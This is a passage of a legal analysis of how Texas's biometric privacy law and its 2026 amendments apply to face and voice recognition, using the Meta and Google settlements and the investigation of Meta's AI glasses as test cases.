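The rule protects voices less than it first seemed to. The Dallas Express, reporting on the Senate hearing, said the rule was particularly relevant to actors who accuse companies of using their likenesses in AI-generated content. At that point the bill did not contain the exception, which on the broad reading removes protection from recordings that actors post themselves. A company that only imitates voices may also be covered by the training exemption, so the rule matters more for a service that identifies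 speakers. In the podcast case, the service could argue that the guest helped make the recording public by agreeing to appear. But the host published it, and a guest who agrees to publication has not obviously agreed to a voiceprint. The host's own voice is in the same position as a public selfie.

Suppose someone copies a person's public selfie to another site, and a company computes a faceprint from the copy. The company can argue that the exception depends on who made "the image" public, and that the copy shows the same image. The Attorney General would reply that the copier made this copy available. The company's argument is stronger while the original remains public, because the company could have computed the same faceprint from the original.

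The law is harder to apply when someone deletes a picture they had posted. If the company captured the faceprint before the deletion, the person had consented on the broad reading. CUBI gives them no right to withdraw that consent, so the company may keep the faceprint until the ordinary deadline for destruction. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 744* (2026) copies the Texas rule and its exception almost word for word, but also requires companies to let people revoke consent and to destroy the identifier immediately when they do. If the company finds a surviving copy after the deletion, it can point to the words "was made publicly available", which refer to the past. The Attorney General could answer that someone who has taken a picture down is no longer offering it to anyone.

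### Proving who posted the picture

CUBI does not specify who must prove that the exception applies. The Attorney General has to prove a violation, but a court might well expect the company to prove an exception on which it relies, since the company chose the picture and should know where it came from. For each face, it would be wise to record:

- the page where it found the picture, with a saved copy;
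- the account that posted the picture, and when;
- who could see the picture at the time of capture;
- its reason for believing that the account belongs to the person whose face it measured.

The last item is the hardest to obtain from scraped data. An early LexBlog account of Clearview AI described a searchable database of more than three billion images that returned matching photos with links to where they appeared. A link does not establish who posted a picture or whether that person is in it. Account names can be false, and people often post pictures of their children, friends and favourite actors. Usually, at most one of the people in a group photo posted it.

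The company could use software to compare the face in each picture with the account's profile picture. But the software would have to compute faceprints, which is itself a capture, so the company would capture the identifier before knowing whether it was allowed to. Employees could compare the pictures by eye, but they could not check billions of them.

A company could face large penalties even if its filter is fairly accurate. Suppose it computes faceprints of 10,000 Texans from pictures it believes they posted themselves, and it is right about 95 per cent of them. If each faceprint counts as one violation, the other 500 expose it to CUBI penalties of up to $12.5 million on the broad reading. On the narrow reading, all 10,000 could be violations, and the maximum is $250 million.

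A company that can contact the people it wants to include would do better to ask each of them to upload a picture after reading a notice about the faceprint. It would then have consent under subsection (b), so it would not need the exception.

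## Applying the amended law to Meta, Google and smart glasses

Texas sued Meta and Google before HB 149 existed, and both companies settled, so no court has applied the amended law to their products. The products are still good test cases because together they involve naming people in photographs, sorting pictures by face, recognising voices and training software on the results.

### The case against Meta

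Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Meta in Harrison County on 14 February 2022 over a Facebook feature called Tag Suggestions. When someone uploaded a photo, software measured the faces in it and suggested names of friends for the user to label, or "tag". Paxton says that Facebook introduced the feature in 2011, switched it on for all Texans without explaining how it worked, and ran it on nearly every face in uploaded photos for more than a decade.

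In its petition, which Thompson Coburn quotes, the state alleged that Facebook captured identifiers without informed consent, disclosed them to others and failed to destroy them within a reasonable time. It also alleged deception under the DTPA. The state accused Meta of using people's photos to train DeepFace, its face recognition program, according to Vinson & Elkins' *Texas Biometrics Case Highlights Need for Consent*. Biometric Update's *Meta’s $1.4B settlement in Texas biometric data privacy lawsuit approved* reports that Meta insisted it had complied with CUBI and been clear with users. Meta had closed the feature in 2021 and said it had deleted the face data of more than a billion people.

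The two sides reached an agreement in May 2024, weeks before the trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Platforms to Pay $1.4B to Settle Texas Lawsuit* (2024). They filed it on 30 July, and the court entered judgment the same day. Meta admitted nothing, but the judgment forbids it to violate CUBI or the DTPA in relation to biometric data. Meta must pay the $1.4 billion in five instalments: $500 million within 30 days, then $225 million a year until 2028. At CUBI's maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation, that sum would cover only 56,000 violations, although the state alleged that Meta had captured the faces of millions of Texans.

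The settlement also lets Meta ask the state about a planned use of biometric data, and the state has 30 days to respond, according to terms quoted in *Meta's $1.4 billion settlement with Texas includes biometric safe harbor* (Swift, 2024). If the state approves or does not object, it cannot later sue over that use under its biometrics laws unless Meta's description was materially misleading or circumstances change, for example through a "change in applicable legal standards". The state also gives up the argument that the way Meta trained a model makes the model's later use unlawful. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Meta must notify the state of such plans, but the terms cover conduct "for which Meta seeks to confer with the State", which suggests that notice is optional.

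HB 149 may count as a change in legal standards. If it does, the state could reopen any approval it gave before 2026, but it would gain little where the new exemptions protect Meta.

Even when Meta does not ask, the state must send written notice and allow 60 days for talks before suing under those laws, according to the settlement clause reproduced in *Meta Settles Texas Biometric Data Lawsuit for $1.4 Billion* (Hendrix, 2024). The settlement therefore gives Meta a delay that other companies could get only by winning the argument about Chapter 552's cure period. This protection is weaker than a right to cure, because the state can sue after the 60 days even if Meta has changed its conduct, whereas under Chapter 552 a company can block a suit by fixing the violation.

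### The case against Google

Paxton's October 2022 suit against Google concerned Google Photos, the Google Assistant and Nest home devices. Google Photos groups pictures that show similar faces. Voice Match and Face Match let the Assistant recognise a user's voice or face and show that person's information. Some Nest cameras can also notify a homeowner whether a detected face is familiar.

Google spokesperson José Castañeda replied that face groups were visible only to the account holder, who could turn them off, and that Google did not use the photos for advertising. He added that Voice Match and Face Match were off by default, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues Google for compiling Texans’ biometric data* (2022).

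Google settled in 2025 for $1.375 billion, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Meta to pay Texas over $1 billion, overhaul teen features*. The payment also ended privacy suits unrelated to biometrics, so it does not show how much the face and voice claims were worth.

### The same claims in 2026

Suppose that each company had started the same conduct in 2026 and that a court accepted the state's broad view of "commercial purpose".

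| Claim | Likely result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Tag Suggestions | The state wins | The software names people, many of them in other people's photos |
| Training DeepFace | The state probably wins | Facebook used the program to identify people |
| Face groups in Google Photos | Close, with a slight advantage for the state | Whether sorting faces is "uniquely identifying" |
| Voice Match, for guests | Close | Whether identifying the owner ends the exemption for everyone |
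| Nest camera alerts | Google probably wins | The security exemption allows identification |
| Training Google's algorithms | Depends on the algorithm | Whether Google put it into a product that identifies people |

**Tag Suggestions.** The training exemption ends when the purpose of using a system is identification. Facebook had no other reason to compare faces for this feature, even if Meta argues that its software only made a suggestion and the user did the identifying.

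Meta would have a slightly stronger argument on consent, because on the broad reading of the public-image rule, people who post selfies publicly have consented to faceprints from them. That helps little with a feature that finds people in other users' pictures. Suppose Ana posts a public photo of herself with four friends, and the software measures all five faces. Even on the broad reading, the four friends have not consented, so Meta faces CUBI penalties of up to $100,000 for one photograph. If Ana shares the photo only with friends, it is not public, and Meta needs other evidence that she knew about the face recognition and agreed to it. That is hard to show when the feature was on by default.

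HB 149 does not change the claim that Meta kept faceprints too long. Meta could argue that it needed them while its tag-suggestion feature ran, so the one-year limit started only when it closed the feature. That argument is reasonable for people Facebook was still suggesting as tags. It is much weaker for faces that matched nobody, unless Meta had a reason to keep them for later comparisons.

**Training DeepFace.** The amended law lets Meta argue, as it could not in 2022, that training a program to compare faces does not identify anyone. That might have been enough if Meta had kept DeepFace in a laboratory, but Facebook put face recognition into a product that named people, which probably ends the exemption.

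It is unclear whether grouping unnamed faces counts as identification, but Texas has the slightly stronger argument because Google invites users to name the person in each group.

If Google loses on this point, it has few arguments left. The account holder may have consented, but the friends, children and strangers in the album have not, and photos in a private album are not publicly available. Only the account holder can turn the feature off, so that option does not help the others.

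**Voice Match.** An owner who switches on Voice Match after a clear notice has consented. The dispute would be about guests, because the device has to analyse their voices too in order to recognise its owner. Google could argue that it never identifies a guest and only concludes that the guest is not the owner. The state would answer that the exemption ends when "a system" identifies "a specific individual", and that the owner is a specific individual. The state's reading is more literal, but it makes a guest's claim depend on whether the software identifies someone else.

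Google could also rely on the security exemption where the voice check stops a visitor from hearing the owner's messages. It would be harder to argue that choosing the owner's favourite music serves a security purpose. Google's other option is to argue that a measurement it discards within seconds is not a "capture", which CUBI does not define.

**Nest alerts.** A door camera cannot single out strangers unless it recognises the people who live there. Google can therefore defend comparing every visitor's face with saved ones as a way to detect intruders, and the security exemption requires neither consent nor suspicion of a particular visitor. The state could reply that many alerts are only a convenience, such as one telling a parent that a child is home from school. A court might find that persuasive if Google advertised the feature mainly for such uses, but most people buy a door camera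 for security. Google would have more trouble defending Face Match this way, because it recognises people to show them their own information.

Texas alleged that Google's recognition technology improved each time it collected and identified a face or voice. In 2022, that allegation helped the state show that Google had a commercial purpose. If the state made the same allegation in 2026, Google would reply that improving a model is training, which subsection (e)(2) exempts. Google would probably win if the data improved a program that transcribes speech or brightens portraits, unless a court decided that the exemption never covers the capture of biometric data.

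But the allegation was about *recognition* technology, which Google put into products that recognise people. The state could therefore make the same argument as for DeepFace, if it could prove which data Google had used for which model. To help prove this, the state could use a civil investigative demand under Chapter 552 to request a description of a system's training data. The reuse rule would not help, because it covers identifiers that a company captures for training and later uses for something else, whereas Google had allegedly captured them for other purposes and later used them for training.

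### The investigation of Meta's glasses

On 20 May 2026 Paxton announced an investigation of Meta's AI glasses, which record video and audio of the wearer's surroundings. His office sent Meta a civil investigative demand to find out whether it was deceptively misrepresenting how much it uses consumers' data, according to The National Law Review's *Texas AG Opens Investigation Into Meta Glasses* (2026). The announcement raised several concerns:

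- The glasses have a small light to show that they are recording, but a wearer can easily cover it, and it stays off in an "always enabled" mode that continuously processes video.
- Workers at Sama, a Kenyan subcontractor that labels data for Meta, had reportedly watched users' intimate videos, and one said that the software did not always blur faces.
- Meta reportedly planned to add face recognition under the name "Name Tag".

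Meta said it was ready to answer Paxton's questions. It added that they seemed to come from reporting that "doesn't reflect the full picture of our work", according to CBS News' *Texas AG investigates Meta over AI glasses, citing privacy concerns*.

CUBI is hard to apply to the glasses if they don't use face recognition. A video of a stranger is not a biometric identifier until software records the geometry of the stranger's face. Software that blurs faces has to find them first and may measure them in the process, but Meta could argue that this is part of preparing training data. Blurring also makes people harder to identify, so the training exemption would probably apply. A worker who watches an intimate video may seriously invade someone's privacy without anyone violating CUBI.

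### NameTag and code that nobody switched on

On 4 June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that Meta had put much of the NameTag system into its AI app. The code could recognise people in view of the glasses and alert the wearer. Meta had begun sending it to users' phones while publicly saying it was still "thinking through" face recognition. The app was on more than 50 million phones, though Meta had not activated the feature. WIRED found that Meta removed the code one day after the report. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the feature purely exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026).

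Meta would not need an exemption for code that never ran on a wearer's phone, because that code captured no faces there. The exemption matters for any faceprints that Meta computed while building NameTag. Kimery's *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (2026) reports that plaintiffs in private lawsuits accuse Meta of extracting biometric data from Facebook and Instagram photos for the system. AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* reports that two parents and their children in Illinois and California have sued over the unreleased software. Individual Texans cannot sue under CUBI, but the state's Attorney General could bring the same claim, except over conduct that the 2024 settlement released.

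If the allegation is true, Meta would argue that it was developing AI and that nobody had "used or deployed" the system to identify anyone. The state could reply that "deployed" must add something to "used", and that engineers would usually say a recognition system on 50 million phones has been deployed. This is a good argument, but the same subsection also exempts "disseminating" AI. If sending software to customers always counted as deployment, a developer could lose the exemption by doing something it expressly covers. Meta therefore has the better reading while the feature is off. "Deployed" can still add something to "used", because it would cover a feature that is available to customers but that nobody has tried yet.

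The exemption would end if Meta switched NameTag on for wearers. It is less clear whether the earlier training would retroactively become unlawful. The text sets no time limit, so the state could argue that it would. A court would probably hesitate to penalise a company for conduct that was lawful at the time, but could apply CUBI to faceprints that Meta still held after the launch.

### Who captures the face?

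If Meta launched NameTag, it could argue that the wearer, not Meta, captures the faces. Tech Newsday's *Meta faces backlash after facial recognition code found in smart glasses app* (2026) describes software that would turn faces into faceprints and compare them with face data on the user's phone. CUBI would not apply to someone who uses the glasses to remember a neighbour's name, because they have no commercial purpose, but it might apply to a salesperson who uses them to recognise customers.

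The state would answer that Meta wrote the software, decided when it would run and sold it for profit, while the wearer only looked at someone. This argument has some force, but it would also make the maker of any phone with face unlock responsible for captures that never leave the phone. Evidence of what Meta itself keeps or receives would help the state most. WIRED found that the database on the phone was set up to receive updates from Meta. If those updates contained faceprints that Meta had computed, Meta would have captured them itself, and sending them to wearers would be a disclosure. None of CUBI's four exceptions for disclosure covers helping a customer recognise people at a party, even if those people had agreed to appear in the database.

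Bystanders would not have consented merely by being in public. The public-image rule concerns pictures in publicly available sources, and a person walking past a camera has not published one. The glasses' recording light would not be enough either, because it indicates that people may be on video but not that software is measuring their faces.

### Why the investigation focuses on deception

Paxton's demand concerns deception, which suggests a claim under the DTPA. It prohibits false, misleading or deceptive acts in trade, and the state does not have to prove that anyone captured a biometric identifier. HB 149's exemptions in subsection (e) do not help Meta here, because they limit only section 503.001. Meta advertises the glasses as "designed for privacy", so the state could compare that promise with what the workers at Sama saw. It could also ask whether Meta misled customers by describing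 face recognition as an idea when the code for it was already on their phones. Meta would reply that a company can install unfinished code while still deciding whether to use it, which is true of much software.

Suing under the DTPA may also give the state a procedural advantage. *Texas AG’s Settlement of Facial Recognition Suit Is One More Signal* (George and Newman, 2024) names CUBI and the state's general privacy act as laws to which the settlement's 60-day talks apply. If the settlement's definition of "biometrics laws" leaves out the DTPA, the state could bring a deception suit without those talks. Meta would probably argue that a claim about face recognition is a biometric claim whichever statute the state cites.

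The DTPA is still an imperfect substitute for CUBI. Its maximum penalty is lower, and a company can comply by describing its conduct honestly. If Meta clearly announced that its glasses recognised strangers, a deception claim would be difficult, but the strangers would be no better off. The people who read Meta's advertising before buying the glasses are also different from the strangers the glasses recognise.

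Texas does not appear to have sued Meta over the glasses as of early December 2026. Two Democratic US senators have opened their own inquiry, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*.

Meta settled with Texas again on 26 August 2026, for more than $1 billion, over the effects of Facebook and Instagram on children. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Texas announced this settlement separately from a larger agreement with 47 states. MLex's *Meta settles with Texas for over $1bn over child safety* (2026) summarises Paxton's statement as referring to "claims over child safety". That description does not suggest that Meta was also released from claims over the glasses, though a release clause can cover more than a press statement describes.

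The settlement could also raise a new biometric question because it requires stricter age verification (Klibanoff, 2026). Estimating ages from faces would not identify anyone, but comparing a selfie with an identity card very probably would. Meta should therefore get the user's consent before making that comparison, unless it can rely on the security exemption.

### The new Attorney General

The decision about the glasses will probably fall to Nathan Johnson, who becomes attorney general in January 2027. In an interview reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror's *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he’ll scrutinize Paxton’s tenure* (2026), Johnson named consumer protection among the office's most urgent priorities and said Paxton had neglected it. An investigation into whether a company misled its customers fits that priority.

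Johnson is less sympathetic to cases that look political. Paxton's office has dropped almost two dozen lawsuits since the election, and Johnson called them "bogus". He plans to review cases he considers politicised (Klibanoff, 2026, *Democrat Nathan Johnson inherits GOP legal machine as Texas AG*). One candidate for review is Paxton's October suit against OpenAI, which competes with Elon Musk, who was funding Paxton's Senate campaign (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). The glasses investigation is easier to defend as ordinary consumer protection, especially since Democrats in Washington share the concerns behind it.

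*How Texas is already breaking from Ken Paxton's conservative agenda* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Johnson has also said he does not intend to stop enforcing laws merely because he dislikes them. There is no sign that he dislikes this one. All 31 state senators, including Johnson, voted for the version of HB 149 that contains the present exemptions, but that vote does not commit him to reading the exemptions broadly. As Attorney General, he could argue that sorting faces is identification, or that developers need consent to capture faces for training, and leave the companies to persuade a court otherwise.
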